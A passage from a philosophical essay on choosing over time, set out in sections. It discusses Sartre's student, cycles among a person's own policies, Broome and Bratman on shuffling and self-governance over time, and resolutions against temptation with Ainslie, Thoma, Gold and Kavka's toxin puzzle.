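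Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, imagines a range of versions of leaving. Leaving is better than staying at the top of the range, where the journey is easy and the student is likely to do a great deal for France, and worse at the bottom, where he will probably never arrive. Some versions in between are neither definitely better nor definitely worse than staying, although some of these are definitely better than others.

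A vote among the student's time-slices may do little to help him choose, because they may not disagree. Last week, today and next week, he may endorse both commitments and be unable to rank the options. Pettigrew's weighted sum requires numbers, on a single scale, for how much the student values staying and leaving. If he had those numbers, he could already rank the options, and a friend who supplied them would be making the choice for him, as with Aneri's weights.

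### A cycle among three policies

A majority vote among a person's time-slices can produce a cycle, and so can a vote among policies the person endorses at a single moment. Suppose the student has a third option, to join a resistance group in his own town, and a third policy, to live openly and not deceive the people around him.

If he thinks about his mother's needs, staying out of the fighting comes first. The local group comes second because it would keep him nearby, and England comes last. If he thinks about what he can do against the occupation, the local group comes first because he could start at once. England comes second because he might not get there, and staying out comes last. If he thinks about living openly, England comes first because he could fight in uniform there. Staying out comes second because he would only have to keep his opinions to himself. The local group comes last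 because he would have to lie to everyone he knows, including his mother.

| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for his mother | Stay out of it | Local group | England |
| Resist the occupation | Local group | England | Stay out of it |
| Live openly | England | Stay out of it | Local group |

Suppose he compares each pair of options by majority vote among his three policies. Staying out of it beats the local group by two to one, the local group beats England by two to one, and England beats staying out of it by two to one. Whichever option he picks, two of the three policies rank another one higher. If he compares two options first and then compares the winner with the third, the option he leaves until last always wins. A friend who chose the order of the comparisons could therefore lead him to any of the three, even though he followed his own policies at every step.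 Giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third doesn't help, because all three options tie at six points.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, says it is commonly supposed that individual choice raises fewer theoretical problems than collective choice. People often assume that an individual's choices accurately reflect their underlying preferences. If the choices also satisfy certain consistency axioms, theorists can treat the person as maximising a single quantity, expected utility. Kavka questions in his title whether individuals have this advantage, and the student gives a reason to doubt it, because his policies produce a cycle, which violates one of the usual axioms, even without anyone else's preferences being involved.

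The comparison between a person and an electorate has a longer history in decision theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that no single voter dictates the result. Roff (1977), in *Irrational individuals and collective intransitivity*, adapted this theorem to one person's decisions. Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, applied ideas from voting theory to people's choices in a laboratory. They note that when someone faces the same pair of options repeatedly, the choice often fluctuates dramatically within a short time. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, argue that a person who compares risky options attribute by attribute can arrive at a cycle, and that cyclical choices can be justified.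 If they are right, the student's cycle does not show that he is irrational, though he still has to choose one of the three options.

A weighted sum cannot produce a cycle, because three totals on one scale can always be ranked, allowing for ties. To use one, the student would need to know the relative weight of each policy, which the three policies don't specify. He could end the cycle by adopting a further policy that his mother's needs come first, but he would then be making a new decision rather than discovering one he had already made.

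### What a decision adds

Planning theory allows the student to decide without first finding out that one option is better. Broome makes the same point about rational choice in general. Buridan's ass starved between two equally good piles of hay because it had no reason to prefer either one. Broome thinks the ass was irrational. Rationality requires people to choose what they believe they ought to do, but it does not forbid them to choose when they have no such belief.

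Suppose the student decides to stay. Like Aneri, he now plans around his decision. He looks for teaching work in the town and tells the neighbour who had offered to look in on his mother that she need not come. His decision has settled what he will do but not whether staying is better than leaving, and if asked about that, he might still say he does not know.

Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that the student's decision to stay does not give him a new reason to stay that could tip the balance. He uses an objection that he credits to Bratman. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you happen to decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, you would now have one reason for doing it and none against, so you ought to do it. But it is implausible that you could bring this about merely by deciding.

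Ruth Chang thinks that people can create reasons by committing themselves. If the student commits himself to his mother, looking after her becomes more valuable for him. Broome replies that this would help only sometimes. The student would still have to weigh the value he had created against his other values, and the options might still be incomparable. Chang also accepts that people sometimes drift into a choice without making such a commitment. For the planning theory, it is enough that the student has decided. His mother and his friends can then plan around his staying, whether or not he has made it more valuable.

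### Shuffling

Suppose he reconsiders on Tuesday. Nothing has changed and he still cannot rank the options, but he now decides to leave for England. Bratman, using a term from Richard Kraut, calls this shuffling, which means switching between options one cannot rank with no new reason to switch. If he was permitted to choose either option on Monday, it is hard to see why choosing the other one on Tuesday should be wrong.

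In Broome's example of what can go wrong, the student can at first either stay or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, so he can either stay or travel by a more dangerous one, and he takes the dangerous route. He did not turn down a definitely better option on either day. But he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one, and he would clearly have been wrong to choose the dangerous route if he had had all three options at once.

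In this example the student does worse than if he had left at once, but not definitely worse than if he had stayed. More switching can leave him worse off than either steady course would have. To see how, suppose that staying offers ten points of care for his mother, and leaving offers ten points of service to his country. He doesn't know exactly how to weigh care against service, but he is sure that each deserves at least 40 per cent of the total weight. One option is better than another only if it scores higher on every weighting within these limits. Staying and leaving both score between 4 and 6, but which scores higher depends on the weighting, so neither is better.

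Now suppose that each time he switches, the new course offers one point less than the one he gives up. He starts by staying, leaves for 9 points of service, comes back for 8 points of care, leaves again for 7 of service, and comes back for 6 of care. Each switch is an improvement on some weightings and a loss on others, so none is to a worse option. When he first leaves, for example, his score rises from 4 to 5.4 if his country has 60 per cent of the weight, but falls from 6 to 3.6 if his mother does. Yet the 6 points of care he ends up with score at most 3.6, while he would have scored at least 4 by staying throughout, or by leaving at the start and not coming back.

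In 2001 Broome thought that the student did nothing wrong. Intentions tend to persist, so someone who decides to stay will usually turn down the dangerous route, but nothing forbids him to take it. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. This requirement would count against a student who forgot his decision, but not one who reconsidered it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that the student's choices imply a cycle of preferences, in which the student prefers the safe route to the dangerous one, the dangerous route to staying, and staying to the safe route. Rabinowicz thinks such preferences are impermissible. Broome replies that the student may have changed his preference overnight.

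Broome now thinks that incomparability is a kind of vagueness. Like "red", the word "better" has no sharp boundary, and there are many acceptable ways of drawing one. On all of them, the safe route is better than the dangerous one. So on each of them, either the safe route is better than staying, and the student chose wrongly on the first day, or staying is better than the dangerous route, and he chose wrongly on the second. He has definitely made a mistake, though there may be no fact about which choice it was. This explains what is wrong with the two choices taken together, but it does not tell him what to do on the second morning. According to Broome, the fact that the student stayed on the first day, when he could have taken the safe route, is not enough to show that he ought not to leave now.

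### Acting together with oneself

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) tries to explain why the first day's decision should matter on the second. He accepts that a student who shuffles may govern himself at each time, since each choice follows from a value that the student holds and does not think is outweighed. One of Brunero's objections is that if people need a clear standpoint to govern themselves, Bratman's theory gives ambivalent people a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent, though there may be nothing wrong with them. Bratman's description of the student suggests a reply, since the student can know what he is doing and why even though he cannot rank his values.

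The student lacks self-governance over time, which also requires connections between his plans. If his plans were connected, Monday's decision to stay would settle what he does on Tuesday, and Tuesday's plans would fill in what Monday's left open. Shuffling breaks these connections. Bratman allows that self-governance over time comes in degrees. A law student who changes from criminal law to tort law still keeps to her plan of earning a law degree. Sartre's student may similarly keep to a general plan of honouring his loyalties while he changes his mind about how to do so. But he could have kept to both the general plan and his decision to stay, so Bratman says that shuffling makes him less self-governing than he might have been.

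Bratman had earlier based this view on the function of intentions. They settle practical questions in a way that connects a person's activity at different times, and he assumed that self-governance over time consists partly in intentions serving this normal function. Luca Ferrero has objected that an intention's function may be to connect a person's activity only for as long as he judges that the considerations on balance strongly favour the plan. The student never thought that they strongly favoured staying, so if Ferrero is right, the student's intention had no further function when he dropped it. Bratman therefore accepts that his argument is not conclusive, and turns to an analogy with people who act together.

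Other philosophers had already compared a person's plans to an agreement between selves. Edward McClennen, for instance, looked for a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman objects that each party to a bargain must be able to respond to what the other does. If the student breaks Monday's bargain on Tuesday, his Monday self is no longer there to respond. Bratman also treats the student as one agent who acts at different times, whereas Pettigrew thinks of a person as a series of selves with claims on one another. Bratman claims only that the student's plans are connected in some of the ways that connect the intentions of people acting together.

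Bratman's theory lists five conditions that are meant to be enough for people to share an intention, though he does not claim that they are all necessary. Suppose two neighbours dig a vegetable garden together. Suppose also that on Monday the student decides to see the headmaster of the local school on Friday about a teaching job, and on Friday he goes.

| Condition | The two neighbours | The student on Monday and Friday |
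|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they dig the garden, partly because both of them intend it | On Monday he intends to go by way of the intention he will have on Friday; on Friday he intends to carry out Monday's intention |
| Responsiveness and plans that fit | Each intends to adjust to the other, so that one brings spades and the other brings seeds | On Monday he intends his later plans for the meeting to fit the ones he has made; on Friday he intends to act in a way that fits them |
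| Interdependence | Each correctly believes that the two intentions depend on each other to last | Monday's intention depends on his expecting to have it still on Friday; on Friday he may know that he has it only because he formed it on Monday |
| Expected success | Each believes that they will dig the garden if both intentions last | On both days he believes that he will go if his intention lasts |
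| Openness | All of this is out in the open between them | On both days he can know all of this about himself |

The analogy is weakest on causation. Two neighbours can each respond to what the other does. What the student does on Monday can affect what he does on Friday, but not the reverse. On Monday he can respond only to what he expects to do on Friday, and he may be wrong. So he intends responsiveness between his two intentions on both days, but it is not a two-way exchange. Interdependence has the same problem, and Bratman claims only a partial analogue of it. That analogue also fails if conditions on Friday are not what the student expected on Monday.

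Bratman replies that some shared activities have the same asymmetry. The generations who build a cathedral act together, though the masons who finish it can't influence those who laid the foundations. This seems a fair reply to the worry about causes. But suppose a mason in the third generation thinks of another design, which he cannot rank above or below the old one. He might ask why he should give any weight to the first builders' plan. The analogy shows him what connections he would break by changing the design, and perhaps why people value such connections, but it does not yet give him a reason to keep to the plan.

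### Doubts about norms across time

Several philosophers doubt that the student has any such reason. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that, for rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of different people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book, Lenman quotes the view's two principles. According to Synchronicity, each requirement of rationality concerns a single time. According to Impartiality, when you work out what rationality requires of you now, your beliefs about your attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

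Suppose a classmate in the student's position decided yesterday to stay with his own mother. The student might learn something from this, especially if the classmate knew more about the risks of the journey, but it would not settle the student's own question. On Hedden's view, a decision the student himself made yesterday wouldn't settle it either. Hedden supports this view with puzzle cases about personal identity, such as one person splitting into two. If it is unclear in such cases who is the same person as whom, it would be odd if people had to resolve that before they could know what it was rational for them to think.

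Hedden's critics argue that some norms apply across time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm that requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans. If the student decides to stay but keeps putting off looking for work, he may not go wrong on any single day, yet he has not done what his plan requires. *A Reply to the Synchronist* makes a related argument about belief, that there are norms for mental processes, which take time. These are good reasons to doubt Synchronicity, but they don't show that shuffling is irrational. A student who fills in his plan to stay, drops it, and then fills in a plan to leave has obeyed the norm on partial plans both times.

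Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, raises a similar puzzle about a single decision. People form intentions partly so that their earlier thinking will govern what they do later, even if they would decide differently on thinking again. The puzzle is why someone about to act should defer to that earlier thinking. Hinchman adds that the earlier decision loses its authority if the person does think again and changes his mind, as a student who shuffles has done. So even if Hinchman can solve his puzzle, the solution would protect the student's decision only until he reopened the question.

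There are often good reasons not to reopen a decision. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, notes that Bratman appeals both to people's limited time and to the way acting on an intention changes the world so that it makes more sense to continue. After a month at home, the student may have a job, and his mother may have stopped asking the neighbour for help. He then has new reasons to stay, and the options may no longer be incomparable. Pure shuffling is probably less common than the philosophical examples suggest, but it remains possible, particularly in the first days after a decision, when little has changed.

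Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, accepts that self-governance at a time can help explain norms such as means-end coherence, but doubts that any idea of self-governance over time can do the same for norms of stability. The student's case shows why one might share this doubt. He would have trouble guiding his action if his intentions conflicted at one time, but a student who shuffles can guide his action on both Monday and Tuesday. Bratman can reply that the two days lack the right connections, but a sceptic will ask why the student should want them.

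Bratman answers much as he answered Raz and Kolodny, that people who plan typically have self-governance over time as an end, meaning they care about it for its own sake. The student needs this end less than someone facing temptation does (the case in the next section). On the second day he still values looking after his mother, so his standpoint already gives some support to staying. Staying would also continue what he decided the day before, so if he cares about governing his life over time, he has a further consideration in favour of it.

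This answer concedes more to Hedden than it may seem to. The student's reason to stay comes from something he cares about on the second day and what he then knows about the first. Someone who thinks rationality concerns only the present could accept this reason, just as they could accept that a man who cares about finishing a dead friend's book has a reason to finish it. Bratman's answer gives people without the student's concern no reason to stop shuffling. It also gives Tenenbaum only part of what he asks for, because a norm that depends on an end is weaker than one that applies to every rational agent.

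Even for someone who has the end, the reason may not be decisive. Bratman admits that adding a consideration in favour of one of two incomparable options can leave them incomparable, just as a safer route may not make leaving better than staying. So the student may still be unable to rank the options and may be able to switch without being irrational. Bratman can still say that switching makes the student less self-governing over time, and that this counts against switching if he cares about governing himself over time. Bratman also allows that people can decisively reject an old plan, and he doesn't think that governing oneself requires keeping every plan one has made.

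Suppose the student decided on Monday to stay, and on Thursday he asks a friend for a place on a boat to England. The friend doesn't need to know which choice is better, and there may be no answer. She can ask whether anything has happened since Monday and, like Aneri's friend, whether he is really reopening the question. If he has already changed his mind twice, she can remind him what he and his mother lost as a result. But if he says he has thought it over and is going, the planning theory gives her no grounds to hold him to Monday's decision.

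## One glass of wine and Kavka's toxin: when a resolution should hold

Unlike Sartre's student, who cannot rank his options on either day, people facing temptation usually can rank theirs, but they rank them differently at different times. In an example Bratman uses, someone knows in the morning that she will be tempted to drink heavily at a party that night. She thinks this would be a bad idea and resolves to have only one glass. But she also knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that by the next day she will have changed her mind back and will regret it if she did. She learns nothing new in between. When the host offers her a second glass, should she keep her resolution?

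### Counting the hours

A vote among her time-slices seems to favour one glass, since she prefers it both before and after the party. Pettigrew's weighted sum can give the same result. Suppose she values the options like this:

| | Morning | Party | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One glass | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Several glasses | 2 | 9 | 1 |

If each time has a third of the weight, one glass scores 17/3, or about 5.7, and several glasses score 12/3, or 4. Now suppose the host comes round with the bottle three times, and we count the drinker as a separate time-slice each time. With five equal time-slices, one glass scores 25/5, or 5, and several glasses score 30/5, or 6, even though the evening itself is no different. A simple majority vote also flips, from two to one for a single glass to three to two against it.

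Economists who model temptation also divide people into time-slices. In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) cites Strotz's remark that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and notes that in practice the models include only the few who make pivotal decisions. This is harmless if the aim is to predict what each of them will do. But if each also has a vote, a host who offers wine more often creates more pivotal decisions, and so more votes for wine.

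Bratman tentatively defines the "time" in "self-governance at a time" as a short interval in which a person's relevant concerns and plans stay the same, she does not reconsider them, and she has no plan that assigns different steps to different moments. If each interval got a vote, every reconsideration would start a new interval, so the drinker would get more votes for wine the more often she wavered. Bratman doesn't have this problem because he does not add up the intervals.

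A better tally would weight each time-slice by its length, so that splitting an hour in two would not change the total. Suppose the drinker holds her morning values for twelve hours, her party values for four, and her next-day values for four more, until she stops thinking about it at noon. One glass now scores 72 + 16 + 28 = 116, and several glasses score 24 + 36 + 4 = 64.

The result of the vote depends on which hours count. If we leave out the twelve hours before the party, on the grounds that nobody can now do anything for the person she was then, one glass wins by only 44 to 40. If her regret also wears off by ten in the morning instead of noon, several glasses win by 38 to 30. She also sleeps for eight hours after the party, and presumably has preferences while asleep. Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues proposed adding up how people feel at each moment, which would settle which hours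 count. But at eight in the morning, before the party, the drinker feels neither the wine nor the hangover, so her resolution would add nothing to the sum.

### Trouble either way

The drinker is also a problem for the planning theory, even though it does not have to divide up the day. If she stops at one glass, she acts against her evaluation at the party, which we normally think of as a failure to govern herself. Self-governance over time requires self-governance at each relevant time, so she would also fail to govern herself over time. If she drinks more, she acts on her present evaluation but breaks the connection between her morning plan and what she does in the evening. So it looks as if she can't govern herself over time whatever she does, even though sticking to one glass seems a very good example of doing so.

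She could avoid the problem by changing her situation in advance. If she bets her sister that she will stop at one glass, she will have a new reason to stop. If she arranges for someone to keep the wine away from her, she will be like Ulysses tied to the mast, whom Bratman describes as managing himself over time without governing himself. But people sometimes stick to a resolution without such arrangements, and it is less clear how that can be rational.

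### Bargains with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie begins with why preferences reverse at all. In standard economic theory, a reward loses a fixed proportion of its remaining value for every extra hour one has to wait. Someone who discounts in this way and prefers a clear head tomorrow to more wine tonight will go on preferring it when the wine is in front of her. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, argues that both people and animals discount more steeply when a reward is close, according to the formula

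V = A / (1 + kD)

where *V* is the reward's present value, *A* its size, *D* the delay and *k* the person's impatience.

Suppose more wine at nine this evening is worth 3, a clear head at nine tomorrow morning is worth 10, and *k* is a quarter per hour. At eight this morning, the wine is thirteen hours away and worth 3/4.25, or about 0.7. The clear head is twenty-five hours away and worth 10/7.25, or about 1.4. At nine tonight, the wine is worth its full 3, while the clear head, still twelve hours away, is worth 10/4, or 2.5. So she prefers the clear head in the morning and the wine in the evening.

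Now suppose there is another party tomorrow, and she decides about both evenings together. Tomorrow's wine adds 3/7, or about 0.43, and the clear head after it adds 10/10, or 1. The totals are 3.43 for the wine and 3.5 for the clear heads, so she now prefers to stop at one glass on both nights. Ainslie cites experiments in which students and rats waited for larger rewards more often when they had to choose for a whole series at once. With standard discounting, combining the choices would make no difference.

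But the drinker can't choose for tomorrow night, because tomorrow she will be free to do as she likes. Ainslie compares her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Bratman objects that an earlier self cannot respond to a later self's breach. Ainslie accepts that later selves cannot literally retaliate against earlier ones either, but he thinks a loss of confidence has the same effect. If the drinker gives in tonight, she will be less confident that she will hold out in future, so she will have less to lose by giving in again tomorrow.

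He once illustrated this by asking a conference audience to imagine a game. He would go along the rows, and each person would say "cooperate" or "defect". Anyone who defected would get a euro. Each time someone cooperated, everyone in the room would get ten cents. Each player would have only one turn, so nobody could punish her afterwards for defecting, but later players would look at the choices so far to judge what others were likely to do. If a player thought that her cooperating would lead ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise defect, she could expect €1.10 from cooperating and €1 from defecting.

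This is a good reply to the point about retaliation, but it makes the drinker's reason depend on whether tonight sets a precedent. Ainslie imagines an angel telling a smoker who is trying to quit that, whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. In another version, the angel tells her that she will never smoke again. Either way, she seems to have little reason to refuse today's cigarette. If the drinker can convince herself that tonight is a special occasion, she too can have more without expecting to give in at the next party. Ainslie thinks that explicit resolutions make such excuses harder, though they risk making people compulsive. But if the drinker had made no resolution and had only noticed that one heavy evening tends to lead to another, she would have much the same reason to stop. So Ainslie's account is better at explaining how people resist temptation than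 why this morning's decision should count tonight.

### Cooperation without a series

Edward McClennen's proposal applies even when there is only one party to attend. If the drinker expects one glass to lead to several, she may decide to have none. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, because she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best option that remains. But the result is odd, because she prefers one glass to none in the morning, at the party and the next day. McClennen recommends resolute choice, which means adopting the plan that seems best at the start and carrying it out. He thinks this is rational when it leaves some of her time-slices better off than sophisticated choice would, and none worse off. The time-slices are then cooperating for mutual benefit.

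In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) doubts that time-slices can cooperate in this sense. She starts by assuming, as she thinks most rational choice theorists tacitly do, that people act rationally when they do well by the preferences they have at the time. She then considers two ways of understanding time-slices.

If a person's time-slices are separate agents, the drinker at the party never agreed to the morning's resolution and had no say in it. Thoma compares her to a farmer who takes a break halfway through harvesting his field and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished it, expecting help in return. It might be nice of him to help, but if he doesn't care about being nice, refusing isn't irrational. If the time-slices are stages of one agent, the drinker has changed her mind. She is then like a farmer who did promise to help, but whose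 neighbour has since taken a dislike to him and would rather harvest alone. The farmer has no reason to force his help on the neighbour. Thoma does not see how the drinker could be close enough to her morning self to regard the resolution as her own, yet separate enough for her new preferences not to replace the old ones.

McClennen's comparison with having no wine also seems less relevant once the party has started. By the time the host offers a second glass, the drinker has already had her first and can no longer have none, so she gains nothing by reminding herself that one is better than none.

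Thoma makes a related objection to David Gauthier, who argues that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences, and single actions by whether they follow from the best way of deliberating. At the party, the drinker may agree that it would be best to stop at one glass on every future occasion, but the way of deliberating she now likes best allows an exception tonight. Instrumental rationality doesn't require her to treat similar evenings alike. She could use the same reasoning to get out of one of Ainslie's bargains.

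Thoma suggests giving up her starting assumption, because preferences can misrepresent what people care about. If the drinker cares more about tomorrow than about wine even while she is at the party, she should stop at one glass because that serves what she cares about. The arguments about cooperation are then unnecessary, and the drinker's resolution adds nothing. If what she cares about does change, the arguments fail as before. Thoma allows for a special case in which both rankings express what the drinker cares about equally well, and it may then make sense for her to keep to one.

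The earlier preference is not always the truer one either. Thoma mentions Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who, knowing the facts, resolves to give birth without an epidural but then asks for one during labour. Her request may well express what she cares about better than her resolution did.

### Keeping the question closed

Richard Holton thinks the drinker should avoid reconsidering. On his account, people make resolutions to overcome inclinations they expect to have later, and they are weak-willed when they are too ready to abandon their resolutions. When the host offers her another glass, she should say no without thinking about whether it would be nice.

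Bratman agrees that this is often sensible, but he points out that people do reconsider, and then need some other way to resist. Gold adds that, on Holton's view, it would be rational for the drinker to change her mind once she had reopened the question. Gold also finds it strange that the drinker has to ignore a conclusion that is hard to avoid. As soon as she remembers her resolution, she can work out that she has probably come to prefer more wine, because she made the resolution to guard against that preference. Ainslie compares diverting attention with holding one's breath, and says it helps against a short urge but not one that lasts for hours or days.

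### The person as a team

Gold tells the story with biscuits because wine might cloud a person's judgement. Her solution uses team reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who asks "What should I do?" will conclude that she should defect. But players can also ask "What should we do?" and conclude that they should all cooperate. Someone who identifies with the team then does her part. Similarly, the drinker at the party can ask what she should do now, or what would be best for her as a person who exists over time. If she identifies with that person, it is rational for her to stop at one glass.

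Gold compares an intention to a coach's instructions. The drinker works out the best plan in the morning and memorizes it so that she does not need to work it out again at the party. She may not be sure that she will identify with the person by then, but the plan is still worth making in case she does, and remembering it may help her to do so.

This also gives Gold a reply to Thoma. The drinker at the party and her morning self can be different time-slices of the same person. As a time-slice, the drinker may let her new preferences replace the old ones even though, as a person, she hasn't changed her mind. Gold warns that she can also deceive herself by mistaking a passing preference for a change in what she wants as a person.

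Gold admits that having more wine is equally rational, in the instrumental sense, if the drinker identifies with the time-slice. Instrumental rationality can't settle which she should identify with, because the time-slice and the person have different ends. If she chooses the person because the benefit is greater, she also has to explain why she should consider only one person's benefit and not everybody's. Gold therefore looks elsewhere for a reason to identify with the person, and mentions the views of Korsgaard and Bratman.

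If we want to avoid a tally, we face a further problem, because Gold needs some way to say what is best for the person as a whole. If that means adding up the good of all the time-slices, we again have to decide how to divide the day and which hours count. If it means what the person has planned, then the plan has to help determine what is best for her, rather than merely being a way of carrying it out.

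### Caring about one's own self-governance

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman considered someone who has a general policy of having only one glass at dinner but wants a second "just this once". As with the addict's policy about his craving, he argued that her policy better represented where she stood, because her present preference concerned only this evening. He later decided that this kind of argument did not cover enough cases. The drinker at the party, for instance, may have made a resolution only for tonight rather than adopted a general policy.

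It is also not enough for her to notice that she thinks differently at other times. At the party she believes that her evaluations in the morning and the next day are mistaken, so it is not clear why she should bring her present evaluation into line with them.

Bratman's solution is to give her a further end, self-governance over time, which also gave Sartre's student a reason not to shuffle. He appeals to this end because two others seem inadequate. She may simply value steadfastness, but Bratman worries that this amounts to a liking for mental tidiness. She might instead want to keep her earlier efforts from having been in vain. That would make sense if she had already given something up to keep her resolution, but she may have done nothing except make up her mind.

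He describes this end as conditional and reflexive. It is conditional because it applies only when she is carrying out a plan over time and her present standpoint would support a choice that keeps to the plan. If she simply wanted as much self-governance as possible, she would have a reason never to take a nap. The end is reflexive because we count it as part of her standpoint when we ask what that standpoint would support.

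Suppose that at the party her other concerns favour more wine by 9 to 7, and her end of self-governance over time would add 3 to the case for one glass. (The numbers are only an illustration, as Bratman does not use any.) With the end included, one glass wins by 10 to 9, so the condition is met and the end supports keeping her resolution. If her other concerns favoured more wine by 12 to 7, more wine would still win by 12 to 10 with the end included, so the condition would not be met and the end would not apply. The end applies only if her standpoint supports one glass, and her standpoint may support one glass only because of the end. This need not be circular, because we can work out what her standpoint would support with the end included before we say whether the end applies.

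When the condition is met, the drinker no longer has to act against her evaluation. Bratman thinks a person's evaluations depend on what matters to her, and that her standpoint shapes what matters. Once the drinker's standpoint favours one glass, she can come to think one glass is better. She can then govern herself both at the party and over time.

This solution works for people who care enough about governing themselves over time. Unlike Thoma's stable desires, it gives the resolution a role, since without one there would be no plan for her to keep. But Bratman has no direct evidence that people have this end. He infers it because it would explain how willpower can be a form of self-governance, and because temptation is so common that people need something to keep their plans stable. A sceptic might reply that some people who resist temptation are just stubborn.

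### A reward for intending

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) suggests that Bratman's end may support too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* quotes Kavka's description, in which an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before the time comes to drink. You may not hire a hypnotist to give you the intention or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

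Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But they can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon they will either have the money or not, and that drinking will then do nothing but make them ill for a day. If they are sure that they won't drink, it is hard to see how they can intend to.

Bratman considers someone who has somehow formed the intention to drink the toxin and received the money. Drinking it would connect her action this afternoon with her decision last night, so her concern for self-governance over time seems to count in favour of drinking. Bratman thinks this is the wrong result. He could say that avoiding illness will always matter more to her than self-governance, but he has allowed that a concern for self-governance can outweigh the wine drinker's desire for wine. He sees no principled reason why it should always be outweighed in the toxin case.

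He therefore looks at how each person would feel afterwards.

| | Wine | Toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier decision | Have one glass | Drink the toxin |
| Evaluation when the time comes | Better to have more | Better not to drink |
| Later, if she kept to the decision | No regret | Regret |
| Later, if she did not | Regret | No regret |

In Bratman's view, self-governance over time depends on how a person's action fits her later attitudes as well as her earlier ones. When the wine drinker stops at one glass, she acts, in Bratman's metaphor, together with her morning self and her next-day self. Someone who drinks the toxin acts against what she will think later, so her concern for self-governance over time does not support drinking it, and she should let her intention lapse.

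Bratman adds a restriction to keep out mere hindsight. When the drinker looks back, she has to judge her decision by the facts as she believed them when she made it. If she stopped at one glass and later learned that the second bottle was a rare vintage, her disappointment would not count.

### Regret for the wrong reason

In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) objects to an earlier version of this condition, which required anyone forming an intention to expect that they would not regret carrying it out and would regret not carrying it out. Suppose you have to prepare an important lecture on the day you are supposed to drink the toxin, and stopping to reconsider would ruin your concentration. If you drink without reconsidering, you won't regret it, because the lecture matters more to you than avoiding illness. If you reconsider and don't drink, you will regret having reconsidered.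 Both parts of the condition are satisfied, but Hinchman thinks you still can't form the intention. You would have no regrets about doing almost anything that let you keep your mind on the lecture, so the absence of regret doesn't count in favour of drinking the toxin.

Hinchman suggests that the relevant regret is about having trusted yourself. When you carry out an intention without reconsidering it, you trust the judgement of the person you were when you formed it. The day after the party, the drinker can be glad that she trusted the judgement she made on the morning of the party. The lecturer would regret trusting a decision that gave no good reason to drink.

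This seems an improvement, and it is also more informative to a helper than a simple prediction of regret. Suppose a friend knows that the drinker will feel guilty tomorrow if she has a second glass, but only because her mother disapproved of drinking. The friend could still ask whether the drinker had good reasons for her resolution, and whether she would be glad tomorrow to have relied on them.

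### Whether the later self decides

In both cases Bratman sides with the person as she will be afterwards, so he may seem to have given the last time-slice the deciding vote. A majority vote among three time-slices would also give his results. With the wine, the person the next day agrees with the person that morning, and with the toxin, the person looking back agrees with the person deciding whether to drink it.

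But Bratman's view differs from a vote in other cases. Suppose another guest at the party also wants more wine and would also regret it, but has made no resolution. If the next day's self had the deciding vote, both guests should stop at one glass. On Bratman's account, only the first guest has a plan to keep to, though the other may have good reasons to stop, such as the headache. Even for the first guest, expected regret doesn't always settle the matter. If it is her last evening with an old friend who is leaving the country, she may care more about staying up drinking with him than about her resolution. She can then reject her plan and still govern herself at the party.

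More accurately, the later self has a veto. If she would regret having kept to the plan, Bratman's end no longer supports keeping to it. That is still a lot of power, so we need to know which later self has it. On her way home, the drinker may still wish she had drunk more. The next morning she will be glad she did not. Twenty years later, she may think she was too cautious when she was young. Bratman's restriction on hindsight does not exclude this last attitude, because her values have changed, not her knowledge of the facts.

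In 2005 Bratman said that planners normally identify with how they will see things later, but this does not tell us how much later. He now says that the plan itself usually determines the time, at least implicitly, so what matters is what the person will think at the end of the plan. The drinker's plan to resist temptation includes looking back on whether she succeeded, and the plan to get the billionaire's money extends past drinking the toxin.

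This reply works well if the plan's purpose is tied to a particular time. If the drinker resolved to have one glass so that she could work the next day, it makes sense to ask how she will feel then, and not on her way home or in twenty years. The reply works less well if people can set the limits of their plans however they like. Someone might plan to get the million dollars and drink the toxin, and say that her plan ends when she puts down the glass, before she has had time to regret anything. Bratman could answer that the illness is a consequence of what she planned, so she can't exclude it by setting an earlier end to the plan. That seems right, but it means we have to interpret what a plan is about and can't always accept the limits the person sets.

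It is even harder to say when a general policy ends. Someone who has decided to have only one glass of wine at dinner has no last dinner in mind. If she breaks her policy tonight and looks back tomorrow, she may think the extra glass did little harm. If she looks back after a year of such evenings, she may wish she had kept to it. The policy doesn't determine which of these judgments matters. A friend pouring the wine would have to ask her, preferably before dinner, what the policy was for.

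## Parfit's Russian nobleman: commitments made under ideals later abandoned

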